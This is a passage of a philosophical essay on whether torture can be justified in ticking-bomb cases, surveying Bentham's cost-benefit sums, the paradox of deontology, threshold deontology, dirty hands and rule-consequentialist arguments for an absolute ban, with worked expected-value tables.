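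Cost-benefit analysis, unlike act consequentialism, is only a procedure. Officials list the effects they can measure, usually put a price on them, and compare the totals. Bentham sketched an early example in 1798, for policing the roads outside cities, and governments have since applied the method to surveillance and many other matters. Absolutists can use it too. In *The limits of compromise*, Wendt (2024) describes moral restrictions as coming before cost-benefit analysis, so one first sets aside the options that involve killing or lying and then compares the rest. A consequentialist, on the other hand, can object to the procedure if it takes six months in an emergency or leaves out harms that nobody knows how to price.

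### A ticking-bomb sum

Bentham applied his principle to torture. In an 1804 manuscript, he asked whether anyone should hesitate to torture one criminal to rescue a hundred innocent people from torture. According to Just Security's *The Méndez Principles*, he thought torture could be justified only if the person tortured had the information sought and torture was the most likely way to get it.

The police are holding a man, and a bomb will kill 200 people. Torturing him will save them only if he is the right man, he knows where the bomb is, he tells the truth under torture, and there is time to act on what he says. An officer puts each chance at 90%, assuming in each case that the earlier conditions hold. The chance that all four hold is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%, so torture can be expected to save about 131 lives. Bentham wrote that torture may be "more terrible than twenty deaths"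 to its victim, so let the harm count as 20 deaths. On these figures, the expected benefit clearly outweighs the harm. The table shows how the result changes when the officer is less sure.

| Chance of each condition | Chance of all four | Expected lives saved | After subtracting 20 for the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65.6% | 131.2 | +111.2 |
| 80% | 41.0% | 81.9 | +61.9 |
| 70% | 24.0% | 48.0 | +28.0 |
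| 60% | 13.0% | 25.9 | +5.9 |
| 55% | 9.2% | 18.3 | −1.7 |
| 50% | 6.3% | 12.5 | −7.5 |

At 55%, the officer thinks each condition is more likely than not, and the sum tells him to refuse.

The table also overstates the case for torture, because it assumes that the man will say nothing otherwise. If patient questioning would get the truth out of him 75% of the time, torture in the top row raises that chance by only 15 percentage points. That is worth about 22 lives, so the case is nearly even. If questioning is hopeless, but torturing this man adds a 1% chance that the police will take up the practice and use it on 500 people, the expected harm rises by 0.01 × 500 × 20, or 100 deaths. Only the top row then favours torture, by about 11 lives. Nobody can know whether 1% is the right figure, but at 2% no row favours torture.

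Larger stakes have the opposite effect. If the bomb will kill 100,000 people, torture is worth trying whenever the chance of success is better than one in 5,000. Suppose the police know that exactly one of a district's thousand residents has the information, but not which one. If they torture all of them, and the last two chances are still 90%, they can expect to save 81,000 lives while doing harm equal to 20,000 deaths. Even allowing for some false leads, the expected benefit outweighs the harm of torturing all thousand, 999 of whom know nothing. Guilt matters to this calculation only because a guilty person is more likely to know something, although people who like the ticking-bomb argument usually picture the torture of a guilty man.

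Weighing consequences can also justify torture in cases short of catastrophe. In manuscripts from the 1770s, Bentham's standard example was an arsonist whose accomplice had escaped. The authorities could put the prisoner on the rack and untie him as soon as he named the accomplice. Bentham worried that a government with this power could become a tyranny, and he proposed to withhold it in most political cases. He also worried that an innocent man with nothing to tell could not make the torture stop. But he contradicted himself about whether torture works. As Just Security points out, only 68 of the roughly 95,000 pages he wrote are about torture, he published none of those 68, and the general editor of his works presumes that he gave up advocating it.

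### The paradox of deontology

The sum will not persuade someone who thinks torture is wrong whatever the numbers. The paradox of deontology is a separate argument that uses only that person's own values. It came up earlier in the case of the officer who may not torture one man to stop two other torturers. If someone thinks killing an innocent person is terrible, she should think five such killings are worse than one. So why may she not kill one person when that is the only way to stop other people from killing five? She cannot answer that the right to life is supremely important, because the five have that right too.

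She can fall back on the agent-centred reply that she is responsible for her own killings and not for other people's. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the same puzzle arises within one person's life. Suppose a man has poisoned five people, now regrets it, and can save them only by killing a sixth person for his organs. Killing the sixth would leave him with one murder instead of five. Most people think he still may not do it, so the prohibition can't simply be a requirement that each of us minimize the number of murders we commit.

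Another reply is that wrongs to different people don't add up, just as the two skiers were not a third person with a complaint of their own. Five killings then don't combine into a larger wrong that someone could prevent. Philosophers call this idea the separateness of persons. But if wrongs don't add up, harms shouldn't either. The bystander in Trolley would then have no reason to turn the trolley away from five workers towards one. If it were heading for the one, he would have no reason against turning it towards the five. Some philosophers accept part of this and would toss a coin, or a weighted coin, to decide whom to save. Many deontologists would save the larger number, so they need a different reply to the paradox.

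The American philosopher Robert Nozick drew a different conclusion from separateness in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He rejected a "utilitarianism of rights", under which everyone should minimize the total number of rights violations. In his view rights are side constraints, which a person may not violate even to protect rights. Essential Scholars (2022) compare these limits with physical ones, since a person cannot be in two places at once but can commit murder, though they may not. Nozick argued that people lead separate lives and so "no one may be sacrificed for others" (quoted in Reason's *Anarchy, State and Utopia*).

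Side constraints give the verdict that the deontologist wants and make her position consistent, but Nozick's justification for them is more doubtful. The five potential victims are also separate people, each with only one life, and respecting the constraint means letting them die. A sympathetic reviewer in *Reason* complained that Nozick had skipped the question of where rights come from. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) finds that he moves illegitimately from "to some extent" to "entirely". If a person's separateness gives her some protection against being used for others, it doesn't follow that the protection is complete.

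A defender of Nozick can start from the common view that people don't have to give up their own lives whenever that would do the most good. This freedom would be worth little, the defender can argue, if others could take their lives for the same purpose, so others must not. The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler accepted the freedom but doubted that anyone had justified the constraint against taking lives. A woman's permission to refuse to donate her heart concerns her own conduct, and doesn't by itself explain why a surgeon may not take her heart to save five people.

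The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave an account of how a rule could override the weighing of consequences. An exclusionary reason, as he called it, is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. In one of his examples, a woman who is exhausted after a long day declines an investment that she would have to decide on that night. She sets its merits aside because she thinks she is in no state to judge them, not because she thinks it is a bad investment. If the ban on torture works this way, it gives the officer a reason to refuse and also removes the lives he might save from the reasons he may act on, so he has nothing to weigh.

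It is hard to explain why the ban has this power. The tired woman has a good explanation because she would probably judge badly. If the officer's explanation is the same, he is keeping the rule because of its results, and a consequentialist can agree with him. If the ban would exclude the other reasons even for an officer who never made a mistake, Raz's account describes what an absolutist believes without showing that it is true. None of the replies fully removes the paradox. But the paradox doesn't prove consequentialism either, since it assumes that a person who thinks killing is wrong must want as few killings as possible, and that is part of what the two sides disagree about.

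### Transplant

Transplant is the standard case against consequentialism because it has the same structure as the ticking bomb case, but most people react to it in the opposite way. A real surgeon who killed a healthy patient for organs would soon scare people away from hospitals, so philosophers add that the operation will stay secret, that the five recipients will recover fully, and that the surgeon knows this. Consequentialists have tried three answers to this version of the case.

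Some accept that the surgeon should operate. They point out that moral feelings developed in ordinary life, where surgeons don't have perfect secrecy, and they see no reason to trust those feelings in a case this strange. The argument has some force, but it also applies to the ticking bomb. If feelings about strange cases are poor evidence, so is the feeling that the police should torture the bomber.

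Others say that a killing is worse than a natural death, so one killing might be worse than five deaths from organ failure. This answer fails in a variant that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, in which the five need organs because someone tried to murder each of them. If they die, there will be five killings, and if the surgeon operates, there will be one. Most people still think it would be wrong for him to operate.

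The remaining answer is to let the value of an outcome depend on who is judging it. An observer may rank the outcome with the operation higher, while the surgeon ranks it lower because he kills someone in it. Consequentialists who take this view can agree with ordinary opinion in almost every case. But they have given up the idea that everyone should work towards the same good, which was a large part of the theory's appeal. Some philosophers no longer call the result consequentialism.

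Smart reluctantly takes the first course. H. J. McCloskey had imagined a sheriff whose only way to prevent riots that would kill hundreds was to frame and execute an innocent man. McCloskey wrote that Smart was the only contemporary utilitarian he knew of who was happy to let the sheriff do it. Smart objected to the word "happy" but accepted the conclusion, since the alternative was hundreds of painful deaths. He also admitted that the example made him less sure of his method, which was to test feelings about particular cases against the general principle.

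### Williams on the unthinkable and on integrity

In his half of the book, Williams objects to the willingness to weigh everything. Like Anscombe, he takes seriously people who refuse even to consider certain acts. To them, some situations are so monstrous that it is insane to look for the correct decision. Williams observes that a utilitarian will have something to say even about the difference between massacring seven million people and massacring seven million and one. His objection has the same weakness as Anscombe's refusal, because people whose job is to plan cannot decline to think about such choices.

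He also asks what a utilitarian would do about a small, harmless minority whose presence most citizens cannot bear. If enough citizens are severely distressed, the sum may favour removing the minority. A utilitarian can refuse to count feelings that rest on prejudice, arguing that a rational utilitarian wouldn't have them. This is a reasonable amendment, but it means that the theory no longer counts all happiness and unhappiness regardless of its source.

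Williams's best-known objection concerns integrity. Jim, a botanist travelling in South America, comes upon soldiers who are about to shoot twenty villagers as a warning to protesters. As a guest's privilege, the captain offers to free the others if Jim shoots one villager himself. If Jim refuses, the soldiers will shoot all twenty. In a second story, George, an unemployed chemist with a family, can take a job at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he turns it down, a more zealous man will take it.

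On a utilitarian view, Jim should shoot and George should take the job. Williams thinks this is wrong about George and probably right about Jim, but that neither answer is as obvious as utilitarians must find it. Utilitarians hold each person as responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he does, so Jim's decision depends on what the captain plans to do, and George's on how eagerly another chemist would pursue the weapons research. A man may have built his life around opposing such weapons. Utilitarians would have him treat that commitment as one satisfaction among many and drop it when other people's projects change the sum, which Williams calls an attack on his integrity.

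Williams argues that a utilitarian cannot justify George's refusal of the job by counting the misery he would feel in the laboratory. If taking the job is best before anyone counts George's guilt, then his guilt is a mistake by utilitarian standards, and a utilitarian should not give it much weight.

Williams's objection explains well why people feel that consequentialism asks them to stand outside their own lives, but it is weaker as a defence of prohibitions. The nineteen villagers whom Jim could save also have lives and commitments, which end if he refuses. A fanatic can have as much integrity as George. Williams himself does not defend absolute prohibitions, because he thinks it is sensible to reject consequentialism while also believing that, for any kind of act, some situation could be terrible enough to justify it.

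### Why real agents should rarely calculate

Consequentialists often answer these objections by saying that their theory doesn't require anyone to calculate consequences when deciding what to do. Bentham did not expect people to work through his sums before every moral judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the laws of physics determine where a golf ball lands, but golfers don't solve equations before they swing. Similarly, an investment is judged by its return, but an investor may do best by buying an index fund instead of trying to pick winners.

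Smart gives two main reasons for relying on rules of thumb. The first is that there is sometimes no time to deliberate. A man who sees someone drowning should jump in without first considering whether that person is a murderer. The second is bias. Someone thinking of leaving an unhappy marriage will probably exaggerate his own misery and underestimate the harm to his children, so he may get closer to the best result by following ordinary morality.

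Both reasons apply to the frightened officer with the suspect. If he puts each of the four chances at 70% when the true figure is 50%, he thinks torture is worth 28 lives when it does more harm than good. Smart grants that one might prefer to be, and to live among, people too squeamish to frame an innocent man even when that would be best. A consequentialist can say the same about police officers who could never bring themselves to torture. She must then admit that such an officer may one day act wrongly by her own theory and let 200 people die.

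Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, agrees that consequentialists should recommend making moral decisions mainly by rules, but sees a problem for those who then deny that rules help make acts right. These consequentialists teach people to keep a rule while holding that keeping it is sometimes wrong. Others avoid this problem by judging acts by whether they follow the rules with the best results. Smart called that "rule worship", and argued in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism* (1956) that if a rule gives the best results in 99% of cases, it would be monstrous to obey it in a case known to belong to the other 1%.

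Smart compared such a person to a sailor with an almanac that is right 99% of the time. If the sailor has worked out his position directly and is sure of the answer, he would be foolish to trust the almanac instead. But Smart added that if errors in the direct calculation were likely enough, the sailor should stick to the almanac even though he knows it is sometimes wrong. An officer who feels certain about his prisoner is in the same position, so before he acts on his own calculation, he needs to know how often officers who felt equally certain were mistaken.

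## The view that prohibitions hold until the stakes become catastrophic

Many people think the surgeon in Transplant must not kill one patient to save five, but that the police may torture someone if nothing else will save a city. Threshold deontology, which some philosophers call moderate deontology, tries to accommodate both opinions by holding that constraints give way only when the stakes are very high.

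The American legal philosopher Michael Moore declared himself a threshold deontologist in a 1989 article on torture. Alexander (2000) explains in *Deontology at the Threshold* that Moore thinks one may not torture an innocent person to save two or three others from death or torture, but may, and perhaps must, do so if enough people are in danger. Moore set his threshold very high. In a passage that Cook (2017) quotes in *Deontologists Can Be Moderate*, he says that almost none, and perhaps none, of the real decisions made by interrogators in Israel's General Security Service would reach it. Nagel's example of a threshold for killing an innocent person was much lower, at fifty deaths.

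In a footnote to *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick asked whether side constraints could justifiably be violated to avert "catastrophic moral horror", but said he hoped largely to avoid the question. He later explained that he had imagined a sudden rather than gradual shift from applying constraints to weighing consequences.

### A fixed threshold and a sliding one

Let *h* be the harm a person would do by breaking a constraint and *B* the harm she would prevent, both measured in deaths. With a fixed threshold *T*, she may break the constraint only if

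*B* ≥ *T*

and *T* is the same for every constraint. With a sliding threshold, she may do so only if

*B* > *k* × *h*

where *k* is a number much larger than one. The more harm she would do, the more she must prevent. The table assumes that a punch in the nose is a ten-thousandth as bad as a death.

| Act | *h* | Lives she must save if *T* = 1,000 | Lives she must save if *k* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
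| Punching someone in the nose | 0.0001 | 1,000 | More than 0.1, so one is enough |
| Killing one person | 1 | 1,000 | More than 1,000 |
| Killing 50 people | 50 | 1,000 | More than 50,000 |

A fixed threshold gives absurd results. It forbids punching someone to save 999 people, yet once 1,000 lives are at stake, it does not protect the second victim or the fiftieth. Most threshold deontologists therefore prefer some form of sliding scale. Shelly Kagan has distinguished quite a few varieties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a threshold can limit what people are normally free to do. A woman who may usually spend her savings as she likes might lose that freedom if the money would prevent a disaster.

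The sliding form has its own difficulty, because small harms add up. If a headache is a millionth as bad as a death, then with *k* at 1,000 a person may kill someone to prevent slightly more than a billion headaches. The philosopher Samantha Brennan blocks this result by also requiring that everyone who benefits have some minimum at stake, and that at least one of them have as much at stake as the victim. In *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology*, Cook (2017) objects that under these conditions nobody may cut off one person's arm to save a million people's thumbs. However, the million thumbs may count if one more person is about to lose an arm.

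### One life short

Alexander's best-known objection concerns cases just below the threshold. He supposes that torturing an innocent person is permitted only when at least 100 lives are at stake. A terrorist has hidden a bomb and 99 hostages, and the police are holding his mother, who had nothing to do with it. They may not torture her. But a man in a wheelchair is near the bomb, where the blast may injure him but wouldn't kill him. The police trick him into moving closer, where it would. Now 100 lives are at stake, so they torture the mother, the terrorist talks, and everyone survives. Even the man in the wheelchair is better off than if they had left him alone. The same case can be made with a threshold of 1,000 and 999 hostages.

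Cook replies that the trick was itself wrong. The police used the man as a means to torturing someone else, and breaking two constraints requires higher stakes than the minimum that would justify breaking one. With a million lives at stake, he would allow both the trick and the torture. But the man might also move closer voluntarily, since he can expect the police to rescue him once he does. Alexander and Cook agree that a threshold deontologist should refuse to count volunteers, so she needs a rule about how people came to be in danger. Even with such a rule, 99 people will be saved if a tourist takes a wrong turn and ends up beside the bomb.

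Any theory that sorts acts into permissible and impermissible has to draw a line somewhere. A consequentialist, though, draws it where the two options are equally good, so the choice makes little difference to the outcome near the line. At Alexander's threshold, the police must let everyone die if 99 people are at risk but may save them all if 100 are.

A threshold deontologist could answer that torturing the mother is about as grave as letting 100 people die, so on this view too the options are nearly equal at the threshold. This makes the jump less strange. But it also suggests that the deontologist was weighing the deaths against the torture all along, which she had seemed to deny.

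### Whether the number is arbitrary

In *Deontology and the Arbitrary*, the philosopher Anthony Ellis imagines terrorists who will blow up a plane carrying 400 people unless someone commits a murder. Threshold deontologists think it would be wrong to murder one person to save one, but permissible to murder one to save 400. The verdict has to change somewhere in between, and Ellis argues that nothing could justify putting the change at, say, 100 lives instead of 90 or 200. The deontologist thinks murder is wrong in itself, not because of its results, while the deaths on the plane matter as results, so she has no common scale on which to compare them.

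He contrasts this with a driver who breaks the speed limit on a deserted road to get someone with a heart attack to hospital. People may disagree about how fast the driver may go, but they know which considerations are relevant, because speed limits exist to protect life and the driver is trying to save one.

A natural reply is that many ordinary concepts have vague boundaries. No exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest, yet some men are clearly bald. Ellis accepts that an act could become right gradually, and offers a case between saving 56 people and saving 57, in which the murder saves 56 people and the manuscript of a good novel. But gradual change doesn't explain why the change happens where it does. Someone who places it roughly between 50 and 60 has no better reason than someone who places it roughly between 7 and 20.

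Cook accepts that the threshold is a vague range and tries to explain what determines it. If a murder would save between, say, 50 and 100 lives, a person may either commit it or refuse, and above 100 she must commit it. He would find the ends of the range by asking people about many cases and averaging their considered judgments, separately for each culture. He thinks this isn't arbitrary, because the theory was only meant to systematise common sense.

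Ellis had already rejected this kind of answer, arguing that people must be able to criticise their own society's morality. If everyone agreed on 50 without being able to say why, their agreement would be puzzling but wouldn't justify the figure. Cook answers that people can revise their judgments as they reflect. But he also excludes absolutists and strict consequentialists from the average because he considers their views contrary to common sense. Judging by Pew's surveys, there may be many absolutists about torture, and an average that excludes them all can hardly represent what everyone thinks.

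The charge of arbitrariness is still less damaging than it looks, because other theories face it too. Bentham's suggestion that torture may be worse for its victim than twenty deaths is no easier to justify than a threshold of 100. Almost anyone who compares unlike harms will eventually rely on a figure they cannot derive from anything else.

Ellis himself wants to keep the middle ground between absolutism and consequentialism, and he proposes to model this part of morality on law. A legislature that wanted an exception to the law of murder could work out a reasonable range from the law's purpose and then pick a threshold within it, as legislatures often do. The exact threshold would be arbitrary, but harmlessly so. The drawback is that murder would then be wrong because of the purpose of the rule against it, while people usually become deontologists because they think murder is wrong in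 itself.

### The charge of collapse

In *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), Moore replies to Alexander that the threshold fits the rest of the theory, because the most stringent obligation wins both below and above it. In everyday cases, a constraint is more stringent than the duty to prevent harm, but in a catastrophe that duty becomes the more stringent of the two. Moore had earlier compared the view to a dam, where the water rises the whole time but spills over only once it reaches the top.

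This helps answer the complaint that the threshold is ad hoc, but it strengthens another. If good results count against the constraint all along, threshold deontology may just be consequentialism with a heavy weight on one side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing a 1982 paper by the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, says one can perhaps show that the sliding form gives the same verdicts as a consequentialism that puts extra weight on what the agent does herself.

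Suppose a woman counts each death that she causes by breaking a constraint as *k* deaths, and every other death as one. If she kills *h* people, the weighted total is *k* × *h*. If she refuses and *B* people die, the total is *B*. Acting gives the smaller total exactly when *B* > *k* × *h*, which is the sliding rule. With *k* at 1,000, killing one person to save 999 gives a total of 1,000, while refusing gives 999, so she refuses. If two more people are in danger, refusing gives 1,001, so she kills the one person.

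Whether the consequentialist's view matches the sliding rule depends on which of the agent's killings are given extra weight. The repentant poisoner can save his five victims only by killing a sixth person for organs. If he multiplies all his own killings by 1,000, killing the sixth person counts as 1,000 deaths and letting the five die counts as 5,000, so he should kill again. The sliding rule forbids this, since five lives are far fewer than 1,000. To get the same verdict, the consequentialist has to weight only what the poisoner does now, and not what he did last week. She can do this, but a theory in which the same man should rank the same deaths differently from one week to the next is far from the idea of simply making the world better.

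Even a perfect match would show only that the two theories agree about what to do. They could still disagree about why, as two people may both refuse a bribe, one out of honesty and the other for fear of prison. But the match does undermine a claim threshold deontologists might like to make, that they never assign harm to the victim a value that benefits to others can outweigh, because the sliding form sets that value at *k* × *h*.

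The philosopher Saul Smilansky argues that the view is a mixture of deontology and consequentialism rather than a form of either, and that "deontology" should mean only the absolute kind. Cook objects that the mixture is far from even, because a moderate who sets the threshold high enough will agree with the absolutist in nearly every case. The label matters less than what the theory requires once the stakes reach the threshold.

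### How to reason above the threshold

Suppose a disaster will kill 10,000 people and the threshold is 1,000. Killing one innocent person would save 9,000 of them, and killing a second would save ten more. If ordinary consequentialism takes over above the threshold, the second killing is also right, because ten lives are more than one. If the sliding rule still applies to each killing, with *k* at 1,000, the second is forbidden, because it would have to save more than 1,000 people by itself. The sliding rule's answer seems much better, because if a theory protects people from being killed for the benefit of others, they should not lose that protection entirely when someone else's death was necessary.

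The sliding rule doesn't solve every problem. In another of Alexander's cases, the terrorist has hidden 100 hostages in separate places, each with its own bomb. When the police begin to torture his mother, he reveals where one hostage is. Only 99 people are now in danger, which is below the threshold, so it seems the police must stop. The other 99 hostages have served only to make it permissible to rescue one. Alexander compares them to the water below the top of the dam.

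Cook thinks the police should continue, because the torture is justified throughout by the fact that it will save all 100 hostages. He accepts that if the terrorist stops talking after 50 hostages, the torture was never permissible. The police could not have known this when they started. It also follows that a second team of officers, arriving when 99 hostages were left, would not be permitted to start the torture, even though the first team was permitted to continue it.

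In another case, the police torture the terrorist's innocent brother and sister to save 100 people, because they aren't sure that torturing one will be enough. Torturing one person to save 100 is permissible here, but torturing two is not. Alexander asks which sibling the police have wronged. The police might have been justified in torturing either one alone, so neither can claim that the prohibition protected him or her in particular. A threshold deontologist can say that the plan as a whole wronged both, but she then has to explain why each sibling's complaint depends on what the police did to the other.

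### Dirty hands

Some writers think an act can be necessary and still wrong its victim. In a 1973 article on what he called the problem of dirty hands, the political philosopher Michael Walzer imagined a politician who wins office by promising to end a colonial war. A captured rebel leader probably knows where bombs are hidden in apartment buildings around the capital. The politician orders his men to torture the rebel, although he believes torture is always wrong. Walzer thought the politician was right to give the order but also guilty of a crime, and that a good man in his position would know he was guilty. He thought people should worry about giving power to a politician who felt no guilt.

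This seems contradictory if "wrong" means "what one ought not to do". In *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)*, Johnson (2019) tries to keep Walzer's insight without the contradiction. She uses a distinction from Judith Jarvis Thomson, who said that acting against a right always infringes it, but violates it only if the act is impermissible. Above the threshold, killing an innocent person infringes a constraint without violating it. Johnson takes what the killer ought to feel as evidence that the constraint still applies.

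Johnson compares two people who each save a net 10,000 lives. Claudia, a wealthy entrepreneur, gives a million dollars to an efficient charity. Janik can stop a bomb from killing 10,001 people only by killing a bystander whose body contains the detonator. Nobody minds if Claudia is delighted, but we would think something was wrong with Janik if he were. Johnson says Janik should feel what Stephen de Wijze calls "tragic-remorse", a mixture of guilt, shame, anguish and some pride. Janik may also owe something to the bystander's family.

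The comparison captures a difference between threshold deontology and simply counting lives. It is weaker as a reply to the charge that threshold deontology collapses into consequentialism, because consequentialists such as Smart can also want people to be squeamish about killing. The killer's grief also makes little difference to the bystander, who dies either way.

Johnson also argues that respect for persons requires a threshold. Respecting people requires acknowledging them, and she thinks an official who would let any number of people die rather than break a constraint isn't really taking them into account, since nothing about them could change his decision. An absolutist can reply that they would change his decision whenever he could help them without breaking a constraint, for example by sending every available ambulance. Johnson's argument gives a deontologist a reason to want some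 threshold, but she doesn't claim it shows where the threshold is.

### Supreme emergency and who decides

Walzer applied a similar idea to war in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He argued that soldiers may not deliberately kill civilians except in a "supreme emergency", a phrase he took from Churchill. The danger must be close and of an exceptional kind, such as the enslavement or massacre of a whole people. Ordinary defeat isn't enough. These conditions work as a threshold, although Walzer defines it by the kind of danger rather than the number of lives at stake.

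Walzer's main example was the British bombing of German cities. He thought it might have been defensible early in the war, when Britain stood alone, a Nazi victory seemed near, and bombers were its only means of striking Germany. But the bombing continued, and grew much heavier, after the Soviet Union and the United States had entered the war. The raid on Dresden came in February 1945, when Germany was plainly losing. By his standard, most of the German civilian deaths from the bombing came after the emergency had passed.

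In practice, the people who judge whether the threshold has been reached usually gain power by deciding that it has. If the law sets a threshold of 1,000 lives, an interrogation service may torture a prisoner when it expects 1,100 deaths but not when it expects 900. The service makes this estimate itself, often from secret intelligence. It can reach the threshold without luring anyone else into danger, by assuming a larger bomb or a more crowded street. This can happen without anyone lying, because frightened officers who want to act will find the higher figure easier to believe.

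A very high threshold like Moore's gives some protection, since it is harder to claim casually that a whole city is in danger than that one building is. Walzer also noticed that the state is there to punish people who break the law for moral reasons, but usually nobody is there to punish officials who break moral rules for reasons of state. Outsiders may learn what happened only years later, and if no bomb went off, the officials can say that the torture prevented the explosion.

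## The view that a rule should be kept without exception because of its results

If officials gain power by deciding that an emergency is grave enough to justify an exception, one remedy is to take that decision away from them. Suppose a minister agrees with Machan that torture could be right in some emergencies but should always be illegal. She treats the ban as non-negotiable because she expects officials to do less harm under it than under a law with an exception.

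### Judging the rule instead of the act

In *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955), John Rawls distinguishes justifying a practice from justifying an act within it. If a boy asks why a man went to jail yesterday, his father can answer that the man robbed a bank. If the boy asks why people put each other in jail at all, the father has to explain what jails achieve, such as letting everyone else sleep in peace. The first answer gives the kind of reason a judge considers, which is the past crime, and the second gives the kind a legislator considers, which is the law's future effects.

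Rawls used this distinction to answer the objection that a utilitarian would hang an innocent man to deter others. People who raise the objection rarely say who would have the power to do this, so Rawls imagined an institution called "telishment". Under it, senior judges, consulting the police chief and the minister of justice, may convict an innocent man during a crime wave if they think society will benefit. The officials would have to deceive the public systematically, and it is hard to see who could check them. Citizens would not know whether a convict was guilty or whether they might be next. Rawls thought a utilitarian could hardly justify such an institution, even if one secret hanging might do good.

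This argument applies to torture only in part. Telishment depends on deceiving the public, whereas a parliament could authorise torture openly and publish the number of warrants.

Rawls also thought that people inside a practice often have no right to weigh each case. A batter who asks for a fourth strike because it would be best on the whole this time hasn't understood baseball. Someone who makes a promise likewise gives up the right to reconsider it later on general grounds, so that other people can make plans. But torturing a prisoner, unlike striking out, is possible whether or not there is a rule about it. Rawls accepted, too, that a practice may excuse people when keeping to it would have extremely severe consequences. His argument is a good reason to deny officials general discretion, but not to deny them an exception for catastrophes.

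Rule consequentialists extend this approach to morality as a whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* describes a version in which an act is wrong if the best code of rules prohibits it. The best code is the one with the greatest expected value if the overwhelming majority of each new generation accepts it, after subtracting the burden of teaching it. Suppose a simple code would do *n* units of good once accepted, and a more complicated one would do *n* + 5. If the burden of teaching is 1 unit for the simple code and 7 for the complicated one, the simple code is better, with a net value of *n* − 1 rather than *n* − 2. The best code may therefore leave out an exception that would do some good.

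### Why an exception could make things worse

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare divided moral thinking into two levels. At the "critical" level, which Hare pictured an archangel using, a person works out what would be best for everyone affected, as an act utilitarian would. At the "intuitive" level, people apply simple principles they learned growing up, and they can examine those principles critically when they have time. In *Moral Conflicts* (1978), he compares doing without such principles to forgetting how to drive a car and having to decide at every moment what to do with the wheel and the brake.

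Hare relied on simple principles partly because people under stress "cook" their reasoning to suit themselves. They easily persuade themselves that a lie will help them a great deal and harm others very little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* illustrates this with a rule that forbids adultery except when a marriage is already breaking up. If everyone applied it honestly, it might do more good than a complete ban, but a Don Juan would convince himself that a great many marriages were breaking up. Hare's theory therefore distinguishes between the good that comes from people doing what a rule requires and the good that comes from their accepting the rule and trying to follow it. An interrogator may have better motives than Don Juan, but if he expects blame for a missed attack, he also has a reason to conclude too readily that he faces an emergency.

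A rule without exceptions also makes people's behaviour easier to predict. If "do not steal" had a long list of exceptions, thieves would find excuses in it and owners would feel less secure. A man who hears that the police want to question someone of his description will go to the station more readily if he knows that nobody there may hurt him. Philosophers disagree about how far trust depends on firm rules. The 2003 edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* cites John Harsanyi among those who think trust would break down if everyone decided by calculating the overall good, and David Lewis among those who think it would not. Predictability can also help the guilty, since a terrorist who knows that nobody will torture him may find it easier to keep silent.

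In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), the American legal scholar Frederick Schauer thought that following a rule means accepting some wrong results in return for predictability. Suppose a restaurant owner puts up a "No dogs" sign after customers complain about a badly behaved dog. The sign also keeps out quiet dogs, and does nothing about noisy children. If the waiter may admit any dog that seems harmless, he is judging each dog by the rule's purpose instead of following the rule. When he follows the rule, customers know what to expect, and the owner doesn't have to rely on his judgment. An owner with an excellent waiter and relaxed customers may do better without the sign.

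Another reason to keep a rule without exception is that doing so can discourage other people from applying pressure. The American economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can gain by making himself unable to give way. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so the enemy has less hope of frightening it off. If kidnappers know that a government cannot pay ransoms, they have less reason to take its citizens. If the government made an exception for especially important hostages, kidnappers would have a reason to target those people.

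Schelling's point applies mainly to pressure from within the government, since the bomber in London isn't bargaining over whether the police will torture him. An interrogator whose superiors demand results can answer that the law gives him no power to use torture. If the law has an exception, he has to argue that this prisoner doesn't fall under it, and he may have to argue it again the next day.

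### Counting the mistakes

Whether an exception to a ban on torture does more good than harm depends heavily on how well officials judge the claims made under it. Suppose officers make 1,000 claims that only torture will prevent an attack, and one of the claims is true. The officials who review them accept 90% of true claims and 5% of false ones. On average, they will approve 0.9 justified uses of torture and 999 × 0.05, or about 50, unjustified ones. The exception therefore has better results than an absolute ban only if the good done by one justified use exceeds the harm done by about 55 unjustified ones.

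Fewer than 2% of these officials' approvals are correct, even though they reject 95% of false claims. This is because nearly all the claims are false.

In general, let *g* be the share of claims that are genuine, *s* the chance that officials accept a genuine claim, and *f* the chance that they accept a false one. If a justified use does a net amount of good *B* and an unjustified use does harm *H*, the exception pays when

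*g* × *s* × *B* > (1 − *g*) × *f* × *H*

The table reuses the earlier ticking-bomb figures of 200 lives at stake and harm equal to 20 deaths. If torture always works in a genuine emergency, a justified use is worth 180 lives. Each row after the first changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Justified uses | Unjustified uses | Unjustified uses per justified use | Net result in lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
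| Original figures | 0.9 | 50.0 | 55.5 | −837 |
| Officials accept every genuine claim | 1.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | −819 |
| Officials accept 0.5% of false claims | 0.9 | 5.0 | 5.6 | +62 |
| Ten of the 1,000 claims are genuine | 9.0 | 49.5 | 5.5 | +630 |
| A second, independent reviewer must agree | 0.81 | 2.5 | 3.1 | +96 |
| The exception attracts 4,000 more false claims | 0.9 | 250.0 | 277.7 | −4,837 |
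| The bomb would kill 100,000 people | 0.9 | 50.0 | 55.5 | +88,983 |

Getting better at recognising real emergencies hardly helps, because the harm comes from officials accepting false claims of emergency. Rejecting more of those claims changes whether an exception does more good than harm, and so does adding a second reviewer with the same error rates as the first. This supports Dershowitz's proposal that judges issue torture warrants, but only if the judge's mistakes are independent of the officers'. A second review adds little when the judge reads the same faulty intelligence report as the officers, because the judge will often make the same mistake.

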